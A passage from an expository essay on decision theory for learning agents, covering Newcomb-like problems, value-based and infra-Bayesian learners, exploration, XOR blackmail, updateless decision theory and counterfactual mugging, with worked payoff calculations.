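But Oesterheld and colleagues don't need to know which option is better in any round. They add up the rewards the agent has received, and the preference for lotteries with higher means follows as a theorem. So they assume a measure of value but not a theory of which option to choose. The objection is still partly right, because the measure isn't neutral. By averaging rewards, they treat one round with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0 as equal to two rounds with rewards of 0.5. Someone who needs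 a reward every round, for example to eat each day, might prefer the two rewards of 0.5. One could adjust the rewards to reflect this, but the theory doesn't include a method for setting them.

Comparing a reasoner's probabilities with the share of claims that have turned out true can also be misleading. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is tied to a different distant digit of pi, and its claims are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't calculate the digits should give every claim a probability of 50%. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the claims so far are true by the end of it. If the next block is false, the figure falls to at most 10% by the end of that block. Anyone who checked the reasoner's record at either point would conclude that 50% was a bad estimate,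 though no reasoner with the same limits could have done better.

Under the logical induction criterion, a mistake counts against the agent only if some efficient trader could keep profiting from it. By this measure, an agent improves as it stops making mistakes that others with limited computing power could find. A static theory for perfect reasoners doesn't provide this measure, because it counts the 50% as a mistake too.

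## What do learning agents come to choose in Newcomb-like problems?

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent already knows that the predictor is reliable. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, asked where this knowledge comes from. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she criticised taking a model of the world, such as a causal diagram, as given and then asking how to choose with it. She argued that learning a model and deciding with it cannot be separated, because a type of model is meaningful only together with a way to learn models of that type.

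A supporter of CDT would draw a causal diagram with no arrow from the agent's choice to the money in the opaque box, because the predictor filled the box earlier. But an agent that learns everything from experience never observes arrows. It observes that it received $1,000,000 when it took one box and $1,000 when it took both. If its models describe only which observations follow which acts, the model that fits is one in which taking one box makes the money appear.

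Kosoy concluded that any reinforcement learner (a program that learns from rewards which actions to take) will learn to take one box if it faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly. She granted that such learners look like CDT agents, since their models treat actions as uncaused. But the causal links they learn need not be physical.

Chris Leong replied that one can use a model that separates learning from deciding without believing that they are separate. Calculus, for example, gives the volume of a ball even if space is not infinitely divisible. This fairly defends the static treatment of the fishing table, where the woman's choice has no bearing on the weather. It helps less in Newcomb's problem, because CDT and EDT disagree about which features of the model should guide the choice, and Kosoy thinks the method of learning matters there.

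### Foreseeing the act or the policy

Her claim about repeated play is too broad. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate the reward that each act brings in each situation and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. The environment may respond to the learner's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses each act) as well as to the act it takes.

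In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. It does not know how the agent's own random draw will come out. The expected rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

and the agent earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is always to take one box. But a learner that takes one box 90% of the time earns an average of 9 in those rounds and 14 in the rest. Its records favour taking both, so it does so more often, and the predictor fills the box less often. When *p* has fallen to 0.1, the averages are 1 and 6, which still favour taking both. The learner ends up with 5 a round.

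Bell and colleagues prove a general theorem about such learners, with two conditions:

- **Greedy in the limit:** the probability that the learner takes an act whose estimate is within any given margin of the highest tends to 1.
- **Accurate in the limit:** if the learner's policy settles down, its estimates tend to the true expected rewards under that policy.

If the policy of such a learner converges, its limit is *strongly ratifiable* in every situation that the learner visits infinitely often. This extends the idea of a ratifiable act to policies, and means that every act the policy takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows the policy. If some other act were better under the limiting policy, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would move away from that policy. Several standard algorithms satisfy the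 accuracy condition if they try every act infinitely often, adjust their estimates at suitable rates, and face an environment that responds smoothly to their policy.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so no learner covered by the theorem can settle on the best policy. If the predictor instead foresees the act itself, including the result of any random draw, taking one box always brings 10 and taking both always brings 5, so the learner comes to take one box. Bell and colleagues note that this is an ordinary learning problem, even if the predictor sometimes errs, as long as its accuracy is fixed and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee.

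Kosoy's claim therefore holds for predictors of acts and fails for predictors that know only the policy. Later in the same exchange, she said that an agent facing the second kind would struggle to learn from experience that its probabilities affect what it receives. Bell and colleagues think the second kind is more realistic for AI systems, since someone with a program's source code may know how likely it is to choose each option without knowing which it will choose.

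Self-driving cars illustrate the difficulty. If a car drives carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on others, and other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, careful driving may have the better record. But once many careful self-driving cars are on the road and people know how they drive, other drivers cut in front of them more often. The daily comparison doesn't capture this disadvantage, because the drivers are responding to the cars' general policy.

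The gap between the best policy and the one learners can reach may be large. Let *p* now be the probability of the first of two acts. The second act's average reward is −100(p − 1/2)², and the first act's is always 1 higher. The best policy takes the first act 50.5% of the time and gets an average reward of about 0.5 a round. But the first act is better under every policy, so a learner that keeps trying both can settle only on always taking the first, which gets −24 a round.

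The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner's policy will converge. In Death in Damascus without a cost of travel, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A common type of learner takes the act that currently looks best except in a shrinking share of rounds, when it tries something else. Its policy never approaches an even split, so it cannot converge. Learners that give acts with slightly lower estimated values only slightly lower probabilities did converge in experiments on a similar problem, provided that they reduced their randomness slowly. However, Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which even these learners almost surely never converge, because the only ratifiable policy is an equal mixture and a learner close to it tends to move away.

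### A predictor that copies the last round

A predictor can respond to an agent's policy without reading its mind or source code. For example, the large box could hold $1,000,000 if the agent took one box in the previous round and nothing otherwise. After the first round, an agent that always takes both boxes earns $1,000 a round, and one that always takes one box earns $1,000,000.

Ordinary regret holds the contents of the boxes fixed, so it ranks these two agents the wrong way round. The agent that takes both boxes always finds the large box empty. Taking only the large box would have earned it nothing, so it has no regret. The agent that takes only the large box always finds it full. It earns 1,000,000 a round but would have earned 1,001,000 by taking both, so its regret is 1,000 a round.

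Policy regret lets the contents respond, since it asks what the agent would have earned by following another strategy from the beginning. Comparing the two constant strategies gives the following figures per round:

| Strategy | Earnings | Regret with contents fixed | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take both | 1,000 | 0 | 999,000 |
| Always take one | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Policy regret is a better measure, but a learner still needs a way to find the better strategy. Suppose it decides each round independently and takes one box 90% of the time. The large box is then full 90% of the time, whether the learner takes one box or both, so it earns an average of 900,000 when it takes one box and 901,000 when it takes both. A learner that compares only these averages can't distinguish this predictor from one that knows its policy, and it will come to take both boxes.

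A learner could instead alternate between taking one box for 100 rounds and taking both for 100 rounds. In each block of taking one box, it finds the large box empty once and full 99 times, for an average of 990,000 per round. In each block of taking both, it finds the large box full once and averages 11,000 per round. This learner will come to take one box, because it judges each strategy by its results over 100 rounds and so includes most of the predictor's response in its estimate. Bell and colleagues report similar results from earlier studies of learners that assign values directly to policies. Those learners usually come to prefer the policy that EDT would rate highest.

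A learner can also discover the rule round by round if it remembers its last act and counts future rewards. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round. Taking only one box is therefore better if the learner values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent today.

### Trying acts that look bad

None of these learners could learn anything about an act it never took. The case of the five- and ten-dollar bills shows why this matters even when nobody is predicting the agent. Suppose a learner starts out estimating that the five is worth $5 and the ten is worth nothing. It takes the five and receives $5, which confirms its estimate. It can repeat this forever without getting any evidence about the ten.

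The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an act that doesn't look best. If the learner picks a bill at random in one round out of 100, it takes the ten about once in 200 rounds while it still prefers the five. It soon learns what the ten is worth and comes to prefer it. Exploration also removes the zero-over-zero problem.

After that, exploring costs the learner an average of 2.5 cents a round, because it takes the five as an experiment about once in 200 rounds. It can reduce this cost by exploring less often over time, as long as the rate doesn't fall too quickly. If it explores with probability 1/n in round *n*, the expected number of experiments grows without limit. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the expected total is less than two, and the learner may never try the ten.

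Even an experimentation rate of 1/n can fall too fast for a learner that forms separate beliefs about separate kinds of round, as a logical inductor can. Over rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the expected number of experiments is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.11, so the learner could believe forever that the ten is worthless in just those rounds. To prevent this, it must keep experimenting within every set of rounds that it can easily pick out, although experiments may become a vanishing share of all its rounds.

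An agent that explores learns what happens when it takes an act *as an experiment*, which may differ from what happens when it takes the act for ordinary reasons. In the Troll Bridge problem, crossing a bridge is worth 1 and staying put is worth 0.5, but a troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with nothing, exactly when the agent crosses in order to explore. A learner that crosses only as an experiment always gets nothing for crossing, so it keeps staying put, though a deliberate crossing would have succeeded. A predictor that foresees an agent's intentions but not its random experiments misleads a learner in a similar way. An agent that intends to take one box but takes both as an experiment gets $1,001,000 and concludes that taking both is better. So the difficulty is not limited to Troll Bridge, which one can dismiss as unfair because the troll attacks the agent's means of learning.

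Exploration can thus lead a learner to the ten-dollar bill and away from taking one box. Bell and colleagues show that a learner that stops exploring need only meet a weaker condition, that the acts it still takes are equally good under its policy. Any policy of always taking the same act meets this condition, so such a learner might go on taking one box, or the five-dollar bill.

### XOR blackmail

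Taking one box is the recommendation of EDT, so a learner that does so may simply have learned to follow EDT. Kosoy proposed a second test, XOR blackmail, in which CDT does better. An agent's house has termites with probability 0.01, and they would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these statements is true:

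- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent will refuse to pay.

If an agent has received the letter, paying would mean that the house has no termites. EDT therefore recommends paying, because paying indicates a loss of $1,000 and refusing indicates a loss of $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

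An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever it has no termites, and an agent that would refuse gets it only when it has them. Their average losses per round are

pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

refuse: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Paying changes how often the letter comes and leaves the termites exactly as common as before, so it costs an extra $990 a round.

A value-based learner that faces this problem repeatedly is likely to pay. After receiving a letter, it has lost $1,000 whenever it paid and $1,000,000 whenever it refused. Its estimates start only when the letter arrives, so they do not reflect that it gets most of the letters because it is ready to pay. Finnveden said in the discussion that simple learners of this type adopt EDT's policy in most or all situations. If the predictor foresees acts, a learner that chooses whatever has gone with high rewards tends to earn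 a lot in Newcomb's problem but also to pay this blackmailer.

### Learning with incomplete models

Kosoy's solution was to let the learner use incomplete models, which describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns probabilities to everything the agent might observe, and an embedded agent cannot hope to get them exactly right. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy used the example of an endless string of bits. A model might specify that every second bit is 0 and allow the others to be anything, including a sequence that no computer could produce.

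She and Alex Appel developed this idea into a theory called infra-Bayesianism, which they began to present in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent has a prior over these sets but assigns no probabilities to the distributions within a set. For each hypothesis, it judges a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. If the hypothesis is true, the policy's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least that high.

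In XOR blackmail, one such hypothesis is that termites come with probability 0.01 whatever the agent does, which leaves open when letters arrive. If this is true, an agent that always refuses is guaranteed to lose at most 10,000 a round on average. A learner that can learn this hypothesis must eventually do at least that well. Paying costs 10,990 a round on average, so the learner must eventually refuse.

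A rival hypothesis is that there are no termites whenever the agent receives a letter and pays. This also fits everything the agent will ever observe, but it leaves open whether a letter will arrive. In the worst case, every round has termites and no letter, so the hypothesis guarantees only that the agent will lose no more than 1,000,000 a round. It therefore gives the agent no reason to pay. The learner needs to find out only which guarantees hold, not which hypothesis describes physical causes. The learners of Oesterheld and colleagues similarly test hypotheses by the rewards they promise.

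*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, part of an introductory series by Brittany Gelb, includes the prediction in the model. The model leaves open which policy the predictor expects, and treats any act that would prove the predictor wrong as a contradiction. Contradictory outcomes add nothing to the expected loss. In dollars, the expected losses are:

| | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
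|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10,990 | 0 | 10,990 |
| Refuse | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

For example, if the agent pays but the predictor expected it to refuse, a letter comes only when there are termites, which is 1% of the time. Paying then contradicts the prediction, so these cases count as zero loss, and the agent loses nothing in the other 99%. For each policy, a correct prediction is among the worst cases, so the agent compares an expected loss of 10,990 for paying with 10,000 for refusing, and refuses. The same method leads it to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and to pay in counterfactual mugging, where an agent pays a predictor after losing a coin toss.

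In the interview, Kosoy described an earlier version of this device, in which a false prediction sends the agent to a state of infinite utility. This discourages wishful thinking, because an agent that plans for the worst never relies on reaching that state and so plans as if the predictor will be right. The assumption is also consistent with all the agent's evidence, because the agent never sees a good predictor fail.

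The device works only if a false prediction could be discovered. In transparent Newcomb, suppose an agent would leave the small box if it saw that the large one was full, but the predictor wrongly expects it to take both. The predictor leaves the large box empty, so the agent never sees a full one and nothing contradicts the prediction. Even with the better policy, the agent's worst case is an empty large box, so it has no reason to adopt that policy.

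Kosoy's theory therefore applies fully only when outcomes don't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. She suggested that this might be a reasonable test of whether a problem is fair. Adding a little noise gets around this limitation. If the predictor sometimes fills the large box at random, the agent has some chance of showing that the prediction was wrong. Making the agent occasionally act at random has a similar effect, if the prediction has to match the resulting act. Kosoy found this solution somewhat artificial, though learners often need randomness anyway to explore.

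### Infra-Bayesian learners in 2025 and 2026

Low regret is central to Kosoy's argument, since it is what obliges a learner to take advantage of a true model. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure regret against the best reward that a true model guarantees:

regret = T × (best guaranteed reward per round) − (expected total reward over T rounds)

They take the largest value of this over all environments that fit the model, including those that respond to the agent's past actions. A round may also be a whole episode of many steps, in which case the agent chooses a policy for the episode.

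This makes it possible to handle the predictor that expects the agent to repeat its choice from the last round. Suppose each episode lasts 100 rounds, and the agent decides at the start whether to take one box throughout or both. A model may leave open whether the large box is full at the start of an episode, since that depends on the previous episode. It can still guarantee that an agent taking one box throughout will find the large box full at least 99 times, for an average of at least 990,000 per round. Taking both throughout guarantees an average of only 1,000. A learner with low regret against this model must therefore come to take one box in nearly every episode.

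Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on the total shortfall that grow roughly with √T for two broad types of problem, so the average shortfall tends to zero. But their algorithm for learning over episodes isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for problems with few outcomes (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). They tested it on Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box, 10 or nothing in the opaque box, and a predictor that reads the agent's policy with varying accuracy. The agent took one box when accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below, which is the best policy in each case.

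This result offers little support for a claim about learning, because the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they say there is nothing to learn in this setting. The experiment does show that an agent that compares whole policies can take one box even when the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, whereas value-based learners come to take both boxes in that case. It doesn't show how an agent would find out that it was facing such a predictor.

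In another of their experiments, the agent did learn, and the results show that planning for the worst can lead an agent to forgo rewards. One of two options gave a reward more often than the other, but in risky worlds it also carried a small chance of a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian learner that started out believing only 1% were risky suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian learner. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian learner still avoided the better option because of the rare danger, and its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian learner with an accurate prior.

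### Is the repeated problem a different problem?

A supporter of CDT can object that none of this bears on Newcomb's original problem, in which the agent chooses once. If the predictor always predicts the agent's previous choice, taking one box in this round causes the large box to be full in the next. A CDT agent that understood this rule and cared about the next round would take one box because of that effect, as CDT recommends. Its choice would therefore be no evidence about what to do when there is only one round.

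Kosoy replies by asking how an agent in the single case knows that the predictor is reliable. The agent has to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, and it will then again come to believe that taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it.

This reply is stronger if we separate two effects of repetition, which can give the agent a reason to invest in its reputation and can also give it evidence. We can remove the reputational incentive and keep the evidence by supposing that the agent meets a new predictor in every round, and that each one foresees the current act but knows nothing about earlier rounds. The agent's choice in one round then has no effect on the boxes in later rounds. CDT, applied to the physical facts, recommends taking both boxes every time, but a simple learner comes to take one. So the original disagreement can arise in a repeated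 problem too, and the objection succeeds only against versions in which an act affects payoffs in later rounds.

A supporter of CDT may answer that this learner has mistaken a correlation for a cause, and can point to XOR blackmail, where the same mistake leads an agent to pay the blackmailer. This is a good criticism of value-based learners but is less effective against Kosoy's learner. Hers would take one box and still refuse the blackmailer, but only if it starts with suitable incomplete models and has enough rounds to learn which of them hold.

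Demski agreed with Kosoy that learning and deciding belong together, but doubted that repeated rewards could explain everything. He imagined a predictor that learns from the agent's past choices, with such long gaps between meetings that the agent cares very little about the next one. Kosoy answered that such an agent should take both boxes, because it prefers the extra money now. Her theory is about patient agents, since an agent that starts out ignorant and cares only about the near future has no time to learn.

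Demski then changed the example so that the agent and a slower predictor can examine each other's source code and think for a while before they first meet. An agent that would predictably take one box then does better even in the first round, so impatience does not justify taking both. Demski suggested that the agent could spend part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind, trying in each only to do well in that one. It might learn from this to decide early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning.

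Kosoy found this reasonable and sketched a version in which the agent meets the predictor repeatedly. The agent could learn that the predictor cooperates if the agent both cooperates and avoids calculations too demanding for the predictor to follow. Neither Kosoy nor Demski proved that a learner would acquire these habits, and Demski acknowledged that his agent might work out the value of deciding early only when it was too late. Practicing on smaller problems would give an agent experience to use in a problem it meets only once, but what it learned would depend on which smaller problems it considered similar.

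## Can a policy chosen once, at the start, take the place of learning?

A defender of the static view can accept that agents should learn and still deny that learning needs a theory of its own. A way of learning is a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible sequence of experiences. An agent could therefore compare all its possible policies before it starts, choose the best and follow it. If the best policy involves experimenting and changing course, the agent will do both, and a single static choice will explain why.

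### Two days' fishing

Suppose the woman with the boat has two days left in the season. Her usual ground always brings in 0.55 of a boatload. She has now thought of trying the water behind the headland, which she thinks is equally likely to be good or poor. Each day there, she would catch either a full load or nothing. The chance of a full load is 0.9 if the water is good and 0.1 if it is poor.

If she considers only today, the headland is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so she goes to her usual ground. Tomorrow she will know no more than she does now, so she will go there again, for a total of 1.10.

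A policy for both days has to specify where she goes first and, if she tries the headland, what she does after each result. She has six policies:

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ground | Usual ground | 1.10 |
| Usual ground | Headland | 1.05 |
| Headland | Usual ground, whatever she caught | 1.05 |
| Headland | Headland, whatever she caught | 1.00 |
| Headland | Headland after a full load, usual ground after none | 1.185 |
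| Headland | Usual ground after a full load, headland after none | 0.865 |

A full load on the first day would raise her probability that the headland is good to 0.9, which makes a second day there worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After an empty first day, a second day there would be worth 0.18. The fifth policy is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.185. She gives up 0.05 on the first day and gains 0.135 on the second. The best of the six policies already includes the experiment, so she needs no separate rule for exploring.

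The statistician I. J. Good proved a related theorem in 1967. If evidence *e* costs nothing, then

E[maxₐ E(u(a) | e)] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a)]

The left side is the expected value of choosing after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the expected value of choosing without it. Looking first cannot lower the expected value, since the agent can still do what it would have done without looking. If a neighbour told the woman for free whether the headland was good, her expected total would rise to 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.45. The theorem assumes that she updates correctly and that her readiness to act on the evidence doesn't change what happens to her.

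Savage had described the general idea in 1954 with the proverb "look before you leap": a person makes one decision, which is how to act in every situation that may arise. AIXI takes this as far as it can go. It follows the policy π with the highest value of

Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(π, q)

where 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the prior weight of program *q*, as before, and V(π, q) is the total reward that π would earn in the environment *q* generates. All of AIXI's learning follows from this one maximisation.

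### What the choice takes for granted

Reducing learning to an initial choice of policy assumes that the agent starts with a prior, that the prior gives the truth some probability, and that the agent can work out what each policy would lead to.

The prior determines whether the woman learns anything. If her initial probability that the headland is good is *q*, the fifth policy is worth 0.605 + 1.16*q*, which exceeds 1.10 only when *q* is above about 0.43. If she starts at 0.4, she stays on her usual ground both days and never finds out, even if the headland is good. By the static standard she has made no mistake. A longer season would make the experiment worthwhile at lower values of *q*, but under some priors an agent never finds experiments worthwhile. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI can keep following an almost arbitrary policy if its prior gives enough weight to worlds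 where any departure from that policy leads to bad outcomes, even though the prior still covers every computable environment.

A defender can explain the woman's prior of 0.5 by her earlier experience of similar waters, and treat that experience as part of a longer policy. But the longer policy needs an earlier prior, which also needs explaining.

Suppose the season is long and the headland brings a full load only if nobody fished there the day before. Alternating between the two grounds would earn her an average of 0.775 a day. Her prior, however, allows only for a fixed chance of a full load at the headland, either 0.9 or 0.1. She fishes there several days in a row, catches little, concludes that the headland is poor and returns to the other ground, where she earns 0.55 a day. She has updated correctly and followed the best policy under her prior, but she misses the better policy of alternating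 because she gave no weight to the possibility that one day's fishing affects the next day's catch.

She could add that possibility to her list, but Demski and Garrabrant emphasise that an embedded agent is too small to list every possibility. AIXI's hypotheses are also incomplete, because its prior covers only computable environments. AIXI is not computable, so the prior excludes any world that contains it. Researchers call a setting non-realizable if the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. On the AXRP podcast, Kosoy gave embedded agency as an example of a question where non-realizability is an obstacle.

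The remaining difficulty is computation. The woman has six policies to choose from for two days, 42 for three and about 10²⁶ for a week. Her problem is regular enough that she can work backwards from the last day instead of listing them all, but most of life is less regular. Savage thought it ridiculous to choose a policy for one's whole life this way, because no human being could do it. He said one could not even plan a picnic or play chess this way.

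Savage therefore limited his theory to "small worlds", simplified problems that leave out most of the distinctions a person could draw. The two days' fishing is one example. He admitted that he had no general test for whether a small world is a good enough substitute for the larger one. When the woman first thought of the headland, she switched from one small world to another, and no policy she could have chosen within the first would have included that switch.

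The assumptions about truth and computation generally fail for an embedded agent. The assumption of a prior is different, since every agent starts in some state, which one can often describe as a prior. But calling it a prior doesn't explain why it is a good place to start.

### Updateless decision theory

UDT applies the idea of a single choice of policy even where the agent's policy affects what it observes. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

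U(π) = Σₒ P(π → o) · u(o)

where P(π → o) is the probability, according to its prior, that outcome *o* results if it follows π. It never replaces this prior with updated beliefs. Its policy can still prescribe different acts after different observations, so it may behave exactly as if it had learned.

Wei Dai's first version chose an act only for the observation the agent had made. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in rooms numbered 1 and 2, each with buttons A and B, and each copy gets $10 if they press different buttons. The best choice in room 1 depends on what the copy in room 2 does, and since the copies reason in the same way, both may press A. Dai's revised version chooses the whole policy at once, such as "A in room 1, B in room 2", so both copies get $10.

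Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe choosing whole policies as one of two recent insights in the field. The other is the need for logical counterfactuals, an account of what would follow if a program produced an output it does not produce. UDT needs this account to calculate P(π → o). Everitt and colleagues identify a similar gap in Savage's theory, which requires the probability of each outcome given each act but doesn't specify whether to calculate it causally or evidentially.

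In most problems, a UDT agent acts like one that updates. Suppose the agent sees *e* and then acts, and that the result depends only on *e* and that act. Then

U(π) = Σₑ P(e) · E[u | e, π(e)]

Each term contains the agent's response to one observation, so the agent can maximise the terms separately. The best response to *e* is the act that an updating agent would choose after seeing *e*. The woman therefore has no reason to abandon her plan after the first day.

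The two kinds of agent can disagree if the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would do after another, as in transparent Newcomb. Another well-known case is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which a trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails.

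| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The UDT agent pays the $100. A CDT or EDT agent that has updated on tails refuses, because it now gives heads a probability of zero and sees only a loss of $100. It would have committed to paying if it could have done so before the toss. Nesov rules out an advance commitment by having the agent hear of the game only after the coin has landed, and he adds that the agent will never meet Omega again.

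Good's theorem does not cover this case, because the agent's readiness to act on the evidence changes its payoff. An updating agent that could bind itself before the toss should pay almost $4,950 to do so. Everitt and colleagues attribute changes of plan to bad planning, which they prevent by giving the agent a fixed lifetime and calculating its plan recursively. A fixed lifetime doesn't remove the conflict here, because the agent's goals and remaining time are the same before and after the toss.

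### Can an agent learn to pay?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of 0.5 in this calculation come from. The obvious answer is that Omega told the agent the coin was fair. The agent must also believe that Omega rewards people for what they would have done. Kosoy doubted, in the comments on Finnveden's essay, that the agent could learn this from experience.

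Suppose Omega returns every week with a new coin. When the coin lands tails, a simple learner finds that paying always costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it learns to refuse. Nothing it observes in those weeks connects its payments with the $10,000 it might receive in others. Kosoy said that the assumption about Omega was not even in the space of models that her learner considered. The infra-Bayesian method described earlier can represent the assumption, but one of the agent's hypotheses must still include it.

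She suggested letting the agent commit in advance, which would make the assumption testable. If it commits for 100 weeks to paying, it can expect to receive $10,000 about 50 times and lose $100 about 50 times, for an expected net gain of $495,000. If it commits to refusing, it gets nothing. The agent can then learn which commitment does better.

Demski worried that such an agent would make foolish commitments before it knew much about the world, and suffer from them forever. Kosoy answered that commitments have to expire after a finite time. A bad commitment then harms the agent but leaves it free to choose again, unless the agent has fallen into a trap. Kosoy considered traps a separate problem.

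Demski agreed that this generally works, except in some games where the players compete to commit first. But he disliked the arbitrary time limit. Kosoy thought the agent might choose its own limit, as long as it was finite. Demski pointed out that the agent could also set a date by which it would choose a limit, and that one could extend this in many ways. He saw the same difficulty in a scheme where an agent thinks for a limited time before fixing its policy for each day. The less it thinks beforehand, the more it resembles a UDT agent, but the longer it takes to choose well. He hoped a better notion of regret would show which scheme to use.

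Kosoy also doubted that counterfactual mugging is a fair test, because she was not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve it. Still, an agent that expected such situations might want to build a successor that could make commitments. Her doubt is reasonable in Nesov's original case, where the agent gets no warning and meets Omega only once. It is weaker when Omega comes every week, because an agent that refuses misses a gain it could have discovered.

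### Which prior?

Demski told Wentworth that UDT is interesting largely because it keeps an agent's choices consistent over time, but that it ultimately fails because it is static. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* develops this criticism with a case in which Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the *same* coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week instead. Judged by the agent's prior, each week's payment is as good a bargain as the first, so a UDT agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week. The case may be even more uncomfortable if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because a world in which that digit is different is impossible.

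Applying UDT to any of these cases usually means assuming that the agent's prior matches the story. Demski asks how the agent came to have that prior. An agent that has to learn what world it is in needs a broad prior, which also includes strange worlds. He imagines a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward any agent whose policy is to update on what it sees and therefore to refuse Omega. If the prior gives this world a probability of 0.5, a UDT agent on Earth refuses to pay whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950. At a probability of one in a thousand, a reward of about $5 million is enough. Even if the agent has overwhelming evidence that it is on Earth, it gives Lizard World the same weight when choosing its policy.

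A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replied that other imaginary worlds might punish what the lizards reward, so their influences would cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he thought the influences were unlikely to cancel completely. He still expected that a UDT agent with a broad prior would often respond more to such worlds than to its own.

Another commenter argued that ordinary UDT can learn. If one envelope holds $100, the other costs the agent $10,000, and a long calculation would reveal which is which, the best policy is to do the calculation and open the right one. Demski answered with the example of an agent that doesn't know whether it values puppies or rainbows but will see evidence that shows which. It gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if the agent values rainbows, and filling it with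 puppies is worth 90 if it values puppies. Demski then supposes that each possible set of values also cares just as much about what the agent would do in the world where the evidence points the other way. He calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors".

| Policy | Values concern one world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
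| Follow the evidence | 95 | 95 |
| Go against the evidence | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, the UDT agent follows the evidence, as the commenter expected, but in the second it makes rainbows whatever it finds out. Demski accepts that such values may be nonsense but argues that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to remove without learning. UDT can thus reproduce learning with some priors and prevent it with others, but it does not choose between those priors.

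One remedy Demski considers is a condition he calls Eventual Learning. On day *t*, the agent applies UDT using the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to an earlier day f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. Suppose its beliefs lag a year behind its observations. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent always pays, because it has not yet updated on that week's toss. If Omega keeps using one coin, the agent pays for a year and then stops. It also stops obeying the lizards a year after its observations have ruled them out.

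A supporter of UDT can object that paying forever is the best policy under the agent's original prior, so an agent that foresees the change has a reason to commit in advance to preventing it. Demski grants that UDT would be better than updating if one could trust the prior. But people are still finding out which prior they endorse. Someone who had narrowed the choice to two priors, one of them disastrous, would want to learn which was right before acting rather than give both equal weight forever.

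He also wasn't convinced that a UDT agent would want to remain one, since he knew of no theorem showing that it would. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched results on when agents using several versions of UDT would keep their properties over time. But an agent's willingness to keep its decision rule doesn't show that its prior was good.

### Possibilities the agent had not considered

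Updating on evidence, even after a delay, does not help when a possibility was missing from the prior. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, examines this case using the game of Chicken, in which two players drive towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Alice faces a predictor that moves first. If both go straight, she gets −10. If only she swerves, she gets −1, and if only the predictor swerves, she gets 0. The predictor foresees her policy and goes straight only if she would then swerve. Alice therefore commits to going straight whatever she sees, and expects the predictor to swerve.

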